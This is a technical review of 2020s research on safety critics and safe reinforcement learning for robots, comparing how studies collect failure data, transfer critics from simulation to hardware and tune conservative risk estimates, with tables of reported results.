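D is the average distance between the next state in the simulator and the next state in reality. L measures how sharply the expected future cost can change between nearby states, so it is large near the edge of a cliff. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99 when γ is 0.99, so small errors at each step can lead to a large underestimate of future cost. With SQRL's γ of 0.7, the factor is 2.3. A shorter horizon therefore limits the error from an inaccurate simulator, but the critic also gives less warning before a failure.

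Measuring D requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from how much the predicted next state differs between versions of the simulator. It adds this difference to the cost during training, which steers the policy away from situations that are hard to simulate. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it on both a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. These experiments tested whole policies, not critics, but the same penalty could raise a critic's risk estimates where the simulator is least reliable.

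### Tests on real robots

In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter entirely in simulation and used it on a real robot hand without further training. The hand had to move objects into 4,800 target positions without dropping them. With a motion-capture system tracking the object, the hand had 16 drops over 1,200 targets without the filter and 4 over 1,200 with it. With only a depth camera on the wrist, the filter cut drops from 88 to 46.

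Most of the remaining drops involved a wineglass. The filter reduced its drops only from 51 to 40, while drops of the other three objects fell from 37 to 6 in total. The researchers suspect a visual gap between simulation and reality, since the camera-based estimates of the glass's position were sometimes far off. That may not be the whole explanation, because the position estimates for a knife were also sometimes far off, and its drops still fell from 22 to 4.

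Unlike a safety critic, this filter adds a small correction to every action instead of waiting for the estimated risk to cross a threshold. In simulation with a rubber duck, it reduced the share of targets that ended in a drop from 9.1% to 4.5%. A filter that switched to a fallback policy when a critic gave a warning reduced that share only to 8.2%, and the hand reached far fewer targets. Chuang and colleagues observed that an object in an apparently stable grasp could slip after a barely visible change in finger movement, which gives a critic little to base a warning on.

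Their filter also transferred less well to new tasks. The hand picked the duck up from a table and set it upright in 7 of 10 attempts without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. The researchers could not identify the cause, but grasping an object from a table was far outside the filter's training.

Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, tested an actual safety critic on hardware. This master's thesis from Washington University in St. Louis uses a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 metres tall. The critic learned a reachability value in a simulation reconstructed from videos of the laboratory. On the real robot, it checked each walking command and handed control to a safety policy when the value was too low. Li ran the robot through ten layouts in that laboratory, each with a bin close to its path. The table gives the share of runs with a collision:

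| Critic's sensors | Simulation | Real robot, no further training | Real robot, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.49 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Camera | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| LiDAR (laser distance sensor) | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The real layouts were harder than the simulated ones, some of which had no obstacle, so the raw rates exaggerate the loss from transfer. It is fairer to compare each critic with the unprotected robot. By that measure, the camera critic prevented 39% of collisions in simulation and 20% on the real robot, while the LiDAR critic prevented 59% in simulation and 70% on the real robot. With ten runs per critic, the LiDAR figures are compatible with no change, but the camera critic clearly transferred poorly, even though its simulator imitated the room where Li tested it. The safety policy controlled 49% of the camera-guided robot's steps,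 up from 23% in simulation, so a lack of intervention does not explain the collisions.

For fine-tuning, Li steered the robot by remote control and recorded 157 trajectories. The safety signal turned negative whenever the robot came within a metre of an obstacle, so the recordings could include unsafe states without any contact. Like the invisible zone in the Recovery RL preprint, this threshold allows real violations to be collected with little risk of damage, provided that distance is a good measure of danger. Testing the critics did lead to collisions. Li tested six, including three that also used a learned model to predict the next state, and 38 of their 120 real runs included a collision.

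## Running imperfect policies in scenes where they fail: robot studies of 2026

A script fails only in ways its author thought of, while a policy trained on reward may fail rarely or keep repeating the same few failures. In several studies from 2026, people designed scenes in which failure was likely, then ran a learned policy in them to collect its failures. All the failures collected for training or labelling happened in simulation.

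### Obstacles in the path of a trained policy

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) recorded 5,000 runs of a simulated robot arm, 88.6% of which contain a violation. The policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It had to put a bowl or a food item in a basket, on a plate or on top of a drawer.

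The researchers added a milk carton, a wine bottle and a black book to every scene and named one or two of them as objects to avoid. They chose regions where an obstacle could end up beside the object to be picked up, beside its destination or along the arm's likely route, and the simulator drew new positions within these regions for every run. The obstacles can cause different accidents because the carton takes up a lot of space, the bottle topples easily, and the book lies low enough for a carried object to strike it.

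π0.5 received only the ordinary task instruction, with no mention of what to avoid. The researchers added no noise to its actions. It completed the task in 1,324 runs and ran out of time in the other 3,676. Only about 570 runs had no violation, so at least 754 of the successful runs, more than half, must have had one. Anyone who used task success to pick out safe examples would have collected many unsafe ones.

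Tabbara and colleagues made their own dataset because they knew of no manipulation dataset with enough information to label single frames or short clips as safe or unsafe under a given constraint. A video of a bottle falling, for example, may not show exactly when the arm first touched it. Their logs record the position of every object, the arm's distance from each obstacle and what the gripper is holding. One run can therefore provide different labels for "avoid the wine bottle" and "avoid the milk box".

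A frame counts as a failure if the arm, an object it holds or an object it pushes is touching a forbidden obstacle, or if that obstacle has toppled. Recording continues after the first violation, so if a bottle falls early, every later frame counts as a failure, even after the arm has moved away. Frames recorded after an accident don't help a safety critic learn to predict one, so a team would have to cut each recording at its first violation before training a critic on the dataset.

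Tabbara and colleagues used the dataset to test whether vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, could label failures without a simulator. They tested eleven models on 250 failure frames and 250 safe ones. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly labelled 95% of the safe frames but only 56% of the failures, and several others labelled almost every frame safe. They concluded that the models were not yet reliable enough, and took the labels for their critic from the simulator.

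### A critic that reads the constraint as text

Tabbara and colleagues trained the critic with SAC, which collects its own data as it learns, rather than on the 5,000 runs. Training took place in three other simulated tasks: moving a block past obstacles, wiping a table and stacking coloured blocks in a set order. The policies the critic had to correct in these tasks were hand-written controllers. The critic used π0.5's internal representation of the scene, but it was not trained on any of π0.5's failures.

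At each step, π0.5's encoder takes in two camera images, the robot's position and a constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle". It outputs 968 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, which the researchers average into one. The critic uses that vector and the proposed action to estimate the reachability value, which reflects the worst moment still to come if the safety policy takes over after that action. Because the constraint is part of the input, the same critic can rate a movement as safe under one constraint and dangerous under another. During training, the simulator supplied the exact distance to the forbidden objects.

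If the critic rejects an action, the filter samples alternatives and picks the one closest to the original that the critic accepts. The table compares this filter with one that receives exact object positions, over 50 scenes per task:

| Task and measure | No filter | Exact positions | π0.5's representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: runs with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
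| Wiping: runs with a collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking four blocks: correct order | 0% | 94% | 64% |

The stacking controller always reached for the nearest block, and the researchers made sure that block was the wrong one, so the controller scored 0% by design. The filter clearly learned which block the text named, but it was much worse at avoiding collisions. With π0.5's representation, the wiping robot removed hardly any dirt and still hit something in 72% of runs.

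The block-moving robot collided just as often when it had exact positions, so better perception alone would not solve this. Tabbara and colleagues found that when two forbidden objects stood close together, the safety policy could steer the robot away from one and into the other. In a separate block-moving test with one forbidden and one harmless object, the collision rate rose from 26% to 52% when the objects were new to the critic.

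The researchers do not count the collisions that occurred during training. The version with π0.5's representation collected 500,000 steps, but its replay buffer held only 100,000. Most early collisions had probably left the buffer by the end of training, which risks the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described.

### Adding a policy's own episodes to safe demonstrations

In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a hand-designed controller to supply careful behaviour and a learned policy to supply failures. Recovery RL had assigned these roles the other way round. RT-SAFE is a simulated city where an agent has to reach a destination among pedestrians and vehicles. The city keeps moving while the agent decides what to do, so a pedestrian can walk into the agent before it acts.

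The controller used A\*, a search algorithm that finds the best route through a map. It could read pedestrians' speeds directly from the simulator, whereas the learned policy received only camera images and text. Xu and colleagues recorded 105 training episodes of the controller (4,632 transitions) and trained a policy on them with a form of Kostrikov and colleagues' implicit Q-learning. They then ran this policy on the same three maps for another 120 episodes (4,807 transitions), kept both failures and successes, and trained a new policy on both sets of episodes from the original starting point.

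They tested each policy in 32 episodes on two unfamiliar maps:

| Policy | Success | Collisions per episode | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without training | 25.0% | 9.16 | 17.8 |
| Imitation of the expert | 87.5% | 5.28 | 6.7 |
| RL on expert data | 78.1% | 2.81 | 3.7 |
| RL on expert data and the policy's own episodes | 87.5% | 1.59 | 2.0 |

The added episodes raised successes from 25 to 28 and cut total collisions from about 90 to 51. Three extra successes could easily be luck. The fall in collisions is more convincing, although a few crowded episodes could account for much of it.

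Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy's own episodes helped by including situations the expert rarely got into. An expert that keeps its distance from pedestrians provides few examples of what to do when a pedestrian is already too close. But the added episodes also doubled the amount of data, and the researchers did not try adding 120 more expert episodes instead. They also did not report how many of the policy's episodes failed, or test a version with only the successful ones. The improvement could therefore come from the failures, the unfamiliar situations or the larger amount of data.

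Their learned value function also cannot serve directly as a safety critic, because it combines a reward of 1 point per metre of progress with penalties such as 10 points for a collision while moving. A low value may mean that a collision is likely or that the route is slow.

### Keeping collisions out of imitation

In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that adding collisions to a dataset can make a policy less safe. They ran a trained navigation policy in a cluttered simulated room of 10 by 10 metres and stored its successful and failed episodes separately. A tenth of their 200,000 transitions came from episodes that ended in a collision. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so there were at least 100 collisions.

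The difficulty lies in how implicit Q-learning trains its policy. The policy imitates recorded actions, giving each one a weight of

exp(β · A), with A = Q(s,a) − V(s)

where A measures how much better the action is than the estimated value of the state. In this study β was 1. An action that is worse by one unit still gets a weight of 0.37, so the policy continues to imitate it, only less strongly. Wang and colleagues therefore train the value estimates on both kinds of episode but let the policy imitate only the successful ones. They also reduced the share of collision data in each training batch to 1.5%, about four transitions out of 256, to stop the policy from becoming too cautious.

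They tested the policies in three simulated rooms, with 50 navigation tasks in each:

| Training method | Success | Collisions | Collisions in the hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successes | 82.2% | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| Offline RL, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| Offline RL, collisions mixed in | 80.8% | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| Offline RL, collisions kept separate | 85.3% | 10.9% | 25.3% |

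Separating the collision data led to about six fewer collisions per 150 tasks than mixing it in, and about two fewer than leaving it out. The second difference is within the variation between runs. The mixed version also drew 10% of each batch from collision episodes, compared with 1.5% in the separated version, so the experiment doesn't show whether the separation or the smaller share reduced collisions.

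In RT-SAFE, however, mixing in failed episodes went well, probably because Xu and colleagues' policy picks the action with the highest estimated value instead of imitating recorded actions. A recorded mistake can therefore only lower the estimated value of that action. A recovery policy that minimises estimated risk has the same advantage, but one that imitates recorded actions would need the separation.

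### What a high share of failures does to calibration

A safety critic is calibrated if its risk estimates match how often violations follow. Leaving discounting aside, about 20% of the actions it rates at 20% risk should lead to a violation. Calibration matters because the recovery policy takes over when the estimate crosses a fixed threshold. None of these three studies reports a calibration test, but their methods of assembling data affect calibration differently.

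Suppose a robot arm that passes 3 cm from a bottle hits it one time in ten. If designers put the bottle in that position more often, they might record 10,000 passes and 1,000 hits instead of 1,000 passes and 100 hits, but the risk of a hit on each pass is still 10%. If they instead keep all 100 hits from the first 1,000 passes and discard nine-tenths of the safe passes, 100 of the remaining 190 passes are hits, and the critic learns a risk of 53%.

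A high share of violations is therefore less of a problem when it comes from the design of the scenes than from selecting runs by their outcome. Tabbara and colleagues raised the share by placing obstacles, and they report no such selection. In principle, a critic trained on their 5,000 runs could remain calibrated for the same policy in a scene with fewer obstacles.

However, this holds only if the critic's inputs show what makes a scene dangerous. Tabbara and colleagues found that an image without depth often doesn't show whether the arm is touching an obstacle or is just in front of it. Suppose that when the two overlap in the image, they are touching 80% of the time in crowded training scenes but 10% of the time in an ordinary kitchen. The critic would learn the 80% figure and interrupt the robot far too often in the kitchen.

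Wang and colleagues' sampling pushes estimates the other way. Collision data makes up 10% of the dataset but only 1.5% of each batch, so it has about one-seventh of its original weight relative to successes. If half of the recorded passes through a doorway belong to collision episodes, the critic trains as though only 12% did. This matters little to a policy that only compares actions, but a critic with a fixed threshold would warn too late.

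Balanced tests can be misleading for the same reason. On the 500 test frames, about 92% of Gemini's failure alarms were correct. If only 1% of frames were failures and its error rates stayed the same, that figure would drop to 11%. A team that trains a critic in crowded scenes should therefore set its threshold using separate recordings of ordinary scenes, including the safe runs.

### Telling safe actions from unsafe ones

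A policy's failures show where it gets into trouble, but often not what it should have done instead. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured how often π0.5 proposed a safe alternative alongside an unsafe action, in simulated tasks similar to Tabbara and colleagues'. At each of 46,202 decisions, the policy proposed 16 short action sequences, and the simulator labelled each one as safe or unsafe. Only 1,641 decisions (3.6%) had both safe and unsafe proposals. At the rest, the proposals were all safe or all unsafe.

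Bolla scored the trained critics by how often they rated a randomly chosen unsafe example as riskier than a safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across all decisions, the critics scored up to 0.864, but a critic that saw only the state, not the proposed action, also scored 0.864. When the critics compared proposals at the same decision, their scores fell to between 0.551 and 0.560, so they had learned which moments were dangerous but almost nothing about which action to take.

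Such a critic could still trigger a recovery policy, but it would be a poor fit for SQRL, which relies on the critic to choose among the task policy's own proposals. Even a perfect critic would often have had no safe proposal to choose. In one set of tasks, Bolla found no safe alternative among 64 at 43% of the decisions where the policy's first proposal was unsafe. Adding more mixed decisions to the training data slightly improved the ranking, but giving extra weight to the existing ones did not measurably help.

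Work on language-model agents offers a way to produce such contrasts deliberately. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check an agent's tool calls, such as sending a message or changing a file, before the agent carries them out. Their data generator plans a task with one unsafe step and simulates the agent's run, including the tools' responses. It then returns to just before that step and generates two alternatives, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finds a safe way to continue. A fourth run uses the same tools for a harmless task, so that the model does not learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous.

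After supervised training, the guard classified 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Only one run in each group of four is unsafe, so a low share of failures evidently does not prevent excessive caution. Zheng and colleagues then used RL that gives more weight to whichever class the guard is currently less accurate on, which changed the figures to 86.4% and 78.4%. On two benchmarks, the final guard reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3%, while the agent's performance on legitimate tasks fell by 2.8 points.

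The labels also have to mark danger early enough for the robot to recover. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor on runs of a language model steering a simulated car, with labels that recorded only whether the next step caused a failure. The monitor raised the alarm too late for the car to recover, even with a fallback policy that reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way.

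## Pessimistic critics and small hand-labelled sets of unsafe examples

Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 scripted transitions, probably about 18 of which were violations. Pessimistic training, which raises the risk estimates for unfamiliar actions, also lets a critic work with few failures. The critic still needs some recorded failures to distinguish dangerous unfamiliar actions from harmless ones.

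### How Conservative Safety Critics raise risk estimates

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, started from conservative Q-learning, an offline RL method that deliberately underestimates the reward of unfamiliar actions. They reversed its sign so that the critic overestimates risk. Their critic minimises

α · (E_data[Q(s,a)] − E_policy[Q(s,a)]) + ½ · E_data[(Q(s,a) − target)²]

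E_data averages over the recorded actions, and E_policy averages over the actions the current policy would take in the same states. The target is the right-hand side of the usual recursion. Minimising the first part lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for the policy's actions, while the squared term keeps the estimates for recorded actions close to the target.

For a table of values, setting the derivative to zero gives

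Q(s,a) = target + α · (π(a|s) / d(a|s) − 1)

where π(a|s) is how often the policy picks the action in that state and d(a|s) is its share of the recorded actions there. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set α to 0.5. If the policy turns right 30% of the time but only 20% of the recorded actions are right turns, the estimated risk of turning right rises by 0.25. If an action is missing from the data, no squared term holds its estimate down, and it rises to the cap of 1.

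The formula also lowers some estimates. If the policy turns left 20% of the time and 30% of the recorded actions are left turns, the estimate for turning left falls by 0.17. The critic is therefore pessimistic on average over the policy's actions, but not about every one.

### Rejecting actions, and the bound on failures

Before each step, the agent samples an action from its policy and accepts it if the estimated risk is at most

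ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − V)

Here χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode, and V is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. If no action passes after 100 attempts, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

This threshold is very strict. With the paper's values of γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, and a recent failure rate of 1%, ε is 0.0002. An action that made a crash certain 500 steps later, at the end of an episode, would have a risk of 0.0066, over 30 times the threshold. If the recent failure rate is above χ, ε is negative and no action can pass. The fallback rule probably chooses many of the actions, so the critic's ranking of actions may matter more than the size of its estimates. This would help explain why Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5.

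They prove that, with high probability, each policy update satisfies

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · m/(1 − γ)²

- ζ is the error in measuring the recent failure rate, which shrinks as the agent collects more data.
- Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the extra risk in the policy's actions.
- δ limits how much the policy can change in one update.
- m is the largest average change in risk, in any state, from letting the new policy choose the next action instead of the old one.

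More pessimism (a larger Δ) lowers the bound, and larger policy changes raise it. The proof assumes that every action the agent takes has passed the filter, but the fallback rule violates this assumption. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore fails early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

The bound is also loose. With δ = 0.01 and m at its worst-case value of 2, the last term is about 2,800. Cancelling it would require an average overestimate of 28, which is impossible for a critic capped at 1. The bound is useful only if each update changes the risk very little in every state.

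A further theorem bounds the total number of failures. If χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t during training, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so quadrupling the steps at most doubles the bound. The bound also grows with the number of states and actions, which is infinite in the paper's robot tasks.

### Failures during training

The experiments used five simulated tasks: a point and a car that each had to avoid traps, a robot arm that had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot that had to walk without falling. The method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. Two of the competing methods also got close to zero failures, but later in training.

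An agent with a pessimistic critic still had to fail in order to learn. Even with χ set to 0, there were "quite a few failures" at the start, and the failure rate fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent cannot avoid failure entirely if it learns purely online from a yes-or-no failure signal.

### Labelling states without visiting them

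Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried to reduce these early failures in the car task by adding 1,000 transitions to the replay buffer before training began. They marked each one safe or unsafe according to whether the car was inside a trap. All the competing methods had fewer failures with this data, but the pessimistic critic benefited most. They show the result only as curves and do not report how many of the 1,000 transitions were unsafe.

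Bharadhwaj and colleagues credit the pessimistic training because it suits offline data, but they did not test the same critic without it, so their explanation is unconfirmed. The labels may also have helped. In this task, the car "dies" on its 25th step in traps. The environment reports only the death, whereas the hand-made labels mark every state inside a trap and so give the critic an earlier signal. A team could also collect these labels without any deaths by driving the car into a trap and out again.

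Anyone who knows where the traps are can label any position as safe or unsafe in this way, including positions the car has never reached. This is attractive when visiting an unsafe state would do serious damage. Bharadhwaj and colleagues had this situation in mind, although they warn that marking states by hand "is not cheap".

A map cannot show where an action leads. A floor plan of the corridor gives the position of the wall, but only driving the heavy cart reveals that it needs seven steps to stop. Without transitions from driving it, the recursion cannot propagate the risk from the wall back to the dead ends in front of it, where the cart can no longer stop in time.

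A team could collect these transitions without a collision by recording the cart braking on an empty floor, drawing a wall on the map afterwards, and marking every position beyond it as a violation. This works when the constraint concerns position and the obstacle has no effect on the cart before contact, but it doesn't work for toppling or falling. Someone can lay a robot on the floor and label that state unsafe, but learning which stumbles lead to it requires real or simulated falls.

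### ConBaT: a critic trained on 21 to 2,131 crashes

In *ConBaT*, Meng, Vemprala and colleagues (2023) measured how a critic's usefulness depends on the number of recorded crashes. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to imitate safe driving. They then froze it and added a critic that gives safe states a positive score and unsafe states a negative one. When the critic predicts a negative score for the next state, the method corrects the steering slightly.

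Only the last state of each crash counts as unsafe. The 31 or so states before it get no label, and the states before those count as safe. This avoids the mislabelled dead ends that Xue and colleagues describe.

The unlabelled states get their scores from a smoothness term, which penalises the critic if the score drops too quickly from one step to the next. A negative score at the crash therefore lowers the scores just before it, much as the recursion does for an ordinary safety critic. In this test, a critic trained without the smoothness term, which had labels but no information about how states follow one another, was worse than no critic. The policy crashed in 63% of runs with that critic and 35% with no critic. With the smoothness term at its best weight, the policy crashed in 18% of runs.

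All the crashes came from simulation. In the main test, a small car with a laser distance sensor drove around a map of a real office. A planner with access to the map produced 10,000 trajectories, and slight disturbances to the planner caused 2,450 of them to end in a crash. In a simpler racing simulation, the researchers lowered the planner's safety margin at random until some of its routes crashed.

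They tested each version of the office policy from 128 starting positions, for up to 5,000 steps:

| Crashes in the critic's training data | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|
| None (policy without a critic) | 65% |
| 21 | about 74% |
| 106 | higher than every competing method |
| 2,131 | 82% |

The figure for 21 crashes assumes that the reported 9% improvement is in percentage points. If so, training on the first 21 crashes prevented about 12 collisions in 128 runs, and adding the next 2,110 prevented about 10 more. With 21 crashes, the method trailed only SAC, by one percentage point, and SAC had trained over a million simulated steps with no limit on crashes.

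The racing results also show a large gain from the first few crashes. The policy crashed in every run without a critic, in 5.5% of runs with 5% of the crash data, and in 0.8% with all of it. But in both tests, the runs without crash data also had no critic, so part of the first gain may come from having any steering correction.

These small numbers also depend on thousands of safe trajectories, and on crashes that came from the same planner and building as the test. Coverage was a problem in another experiment, where a critic trained on one racetrack prevented every collision on a second track, but the car still crashed in 62% of runs on a third. ConBaT does not raise its risk estimates for unfamiliar states, unlike Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic, and Meng and colleagues found an unsafe area of the office map that ConBaT rated as safe. They suggest that the robot could keep exploring and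 collect new labels, which would mean more crashes.

### DEFENDER: stopping episodes that look like past crashes

*DEFENDER* (Correia and Alexandre, 2023) does not use a critic. At every step, it compares the agent's recent states with stored safe and unsafe demonstrations, using an algorithm that can match two movements even if one is slower. If the current episode is closer to the unsafe demonstrations, the method ends it and gives the agent the task's lowest reward.

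The standard set-up used 50 demonstrations of each kind, which the researchers saved while training an ordinary SAC agent. The table shows the share of 5,000 training episodes that ended in a crash on three simulated tasks:

| Task | SAC alone | 10 demonstrations | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 64% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 40% | 14% | 13% | 13% |
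| Inverted double pendulum | 14% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Ten demonstrations gave most of the benefit in the two walking tasks, but no number of demonstrations helped in the pendulum task. Correia and Alexandre used more failure data than this to choose the filter, because they ranked 576 versions of it on saved SAC episodes from all three tasks. Stopping is harmless only because the simulator can reset the robot, whereas a real robot that stopped mid-hop would fall over.

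A stricter filter cut the pendulum's crashes to 1% with no loss of reward. On Hopper, the same filter eliminated crashes by ending episodes almost immediately, and the average reward fell from 3,474 to 1. Correia and Alexandre concede that a filter can be "overly protective" and that finding a suitable one may take trial and error.

### The price of pessimism

The filter blocks the actions that would correct an overestimated risk, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues' loss can make the error grow. Suppose the policy keeps proposing a harmless action and the filter keeps rejecting it. The action stays rare in the data while its probability under the policy stays high, so π/d remains large and pushes the risk estimate up. This continues until the policy, which is also trained to avoid estimated risk, stops proposing the action.

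Agents can get stuck in this way without a pessimistic critic. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* describes an agent in a simulated island task that received penalties early in training for entering the water. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near its starting point until time ran out. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with two routes to a goal, one short and risky, one long and safe. An agent trained with WCSAC took neither, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the safe route.

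*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) argues that conservative critics also make it harder to learn from risk estimates. If the critic rates a whole region as dangerous, its estimates don't indicate which direction leads to safety. In a driving task with 20 hazards, the error in the slope of the estimated cost was 1.95 for a conservative critic and 0.58 for an ordinary one. The paper's own critic, which applies more pessimism where it is uncertain and where the estimated cost is high, had an error of 0.10.

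They also ran each trained agent ten times on two tasks in which a car has to press the correct button. The table gives the success rate, with the average cost per run in brackets:

| Task | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 50% (0.0) | 70% (7.9) | 100% (15.9) |
| CarButton2 | 0% (0.0) | 80% (14.1) | 100% (13.6) |

The uncertainty-weighted critic completed both tasks reliably, but its cost in CarButton1 was twice the conservative critic's, and both costs were above the limit of 5. The ordinary critic was the most cautious of the three, so pessimistic training cannot be the only cause of blocked exploration.

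To stop uncertain regions from staying off limits, Bethell and colleagues also fill them in with estimates averaged from nearby, better-known states. This helped lower costs during training in both button tasks. However, it adds no new observations, so a small hazard surrounded by safe states could be given a low risk estimate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. A critic that is far too pessimistic would reject everything and stop the agent from acting, so they limit the search to 100 attempts. They also let the user choose the safety limit χ, and found that a stricter limit led to fewer failures but slower learning. They expect the method to fail without further assumptions on tasks where staying safe is difficult from the start, and suggest beginning with easier tasks.

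Blocked exploration matters less when the agent learns only from a fixed dataset, since it could not have tried the blocked actions anyway. In that setting, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost of unsafe and out-of-distribution actions. It also lowers their estimated reward, because a large reward could otherwise outweigh the cost.

For agents that keep learning online, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) combines pessimism about the constraint with an extra reward for exploring. More pessimism made the agent meet the constraint more reliably. In one test, a policy trained in simulation drove a real race car for about ten minutes, producing 25,000 transitions. The researchers trained a cautious starting policy on this data, and the car then improved while staying within its safety limit.

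## Violations already on record: benchmark data and undesired demonstrations

Some unsafe behavior has already been recorded in ordinary use, so collecting it doesn't require running a new unsafe policy. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) proposes learning from such records, including vehicle accidents and toxic chatbot replies that users have reported. *OSIL* (2026), by the same three researchers, gives running red lights as an example of unsafe behavior.

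Both methods start from a small set of trajectories known to be undesirable and a much larger unlabelled set, which may contain both safe and unsafe behaviour. Neither set includes rewards or step-by-step costs. Each label covers a whole trajectory, so it doesn't show when something went wrong.

### Inferring a cost from whole trajectories

SafeMIL uses multiple-instance learning, which trains on labels for groups of items ("bags") rather than for single items. It uses two bags of K trajectories each, one from the undesirable set and one from the unlabelled set. If a share α of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, the unlabelled bag includes at least one safe trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K. When α is 20%, that probability is 20% for a single trajectory and 97% for a bag of 16.

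A neural network assigns each step a cost ĉ between 0 and 1. The score S of a bag is the average total cost of its trajectories, and training minimises

L = −log [exp(S_undesirable) / (exp(S_undesirable) + exp(S_unlabelled))]

The loss falls as the undesirable bag's score rises above the other's.

Suppose every trip has ten steps. The driver runs a red light in one step of each undesirable trip, and in one step of a quarter of the unlabelled trips. Let x be the cost the network assigns to running a red light and y the cost it assigns to any other step. Ignoring discounting, the average scores are x + 9y for the undesirable trips and 0.25x + 9.75y for the unlabelled ones. Training widens the difference, 0.75(x − y), by pushing x towards 1 and y towards 0. The network therefore learns to assign a high cost to running a red light, although no label identified that step.

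The same arithmetic assigns a cost to anything else more common in the undesirable trips. If police recorded most offences at night, the network could learn to assign a cost to darkness. *DexDICE* (2026) raises this objection to a related family of methods, arguing that inferring a hidden cost from demonstrations is ill-posed because many cost functions fit the same data.

SafeMIL uses bags of 128 segments, each five or ten steps long. Many segments of an undesirable trajectory are harmless, but averaging over a large bag reduces their effect. Larger bags improved safety on one task before the benefit levelled off. On another, bags of one and eight segments did slightly better than larger ones.

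The policy then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, weighting each by exp(−C/β), where C is the trajectory's estimated total cost and β is 0.5. A trajectory with an estimated cost of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.82, and one with a cost of 2 gets 0.02.

SafeMIL has no critic, so it can only choose among recorded trajectories. OSIL adds one. It compares pairs of short segments instead of bags, and an extra training term gives steps from the same segment similar internal representations. The critic then learns from the estimated costs through the recursion

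Q(s,a) = ĉ(s,a) + γ · Q(s′,π(s′))

This resembles a safety critic's recursion, but Q adds up all future costs instead of estimating the probability of a violation. The policy is trained to imitate the unlabelled data while lowering Q.

### Costs and returns

Burnwal and colleagues tested both methods on six simulated tasks from DSRL, a public collection that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Three tasks require a walking or swimming robot to stay below a speed limit, and the other three require a point-like robot to avoid hazards or boundaries. SafeMIL received 50 undesirable and 200 unlabelled trajectories per task.

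The table gives each policy's average cost per episode minus that of a reference policy trained on the true rewards and costs. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the reference policy scores 1.

| Task | Cost, plain imitation | Cost, best competing method | Cost, SafeMIL | Return, SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 0.87 |
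| Ant | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| PointCircle2 | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 0.94 |
| PointGoal1 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 1.46 |
| PointButton1 | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 | 0.95 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost in four tasks, including all three with a speed limit. The speed-limit tasks may suit it best, since a robot's current speed shows whether it is breaking the limit. In PointCircle2, its cost was eight times that of the best competitor, and in PointButton1 it did no better than plain imitation.

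Burnwal and colleagues summarise these results as a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best competitor. That figure depends heavily on the reference policy, because dividing by a cost close to the reference's produces a very large ratio. A cost near zero also does not mean that a policy is safe, because the reference algorithm, COptiDICE, exceeded the cost limit in five of these six tasks when Liu and colleagues trained it on the full datasets.

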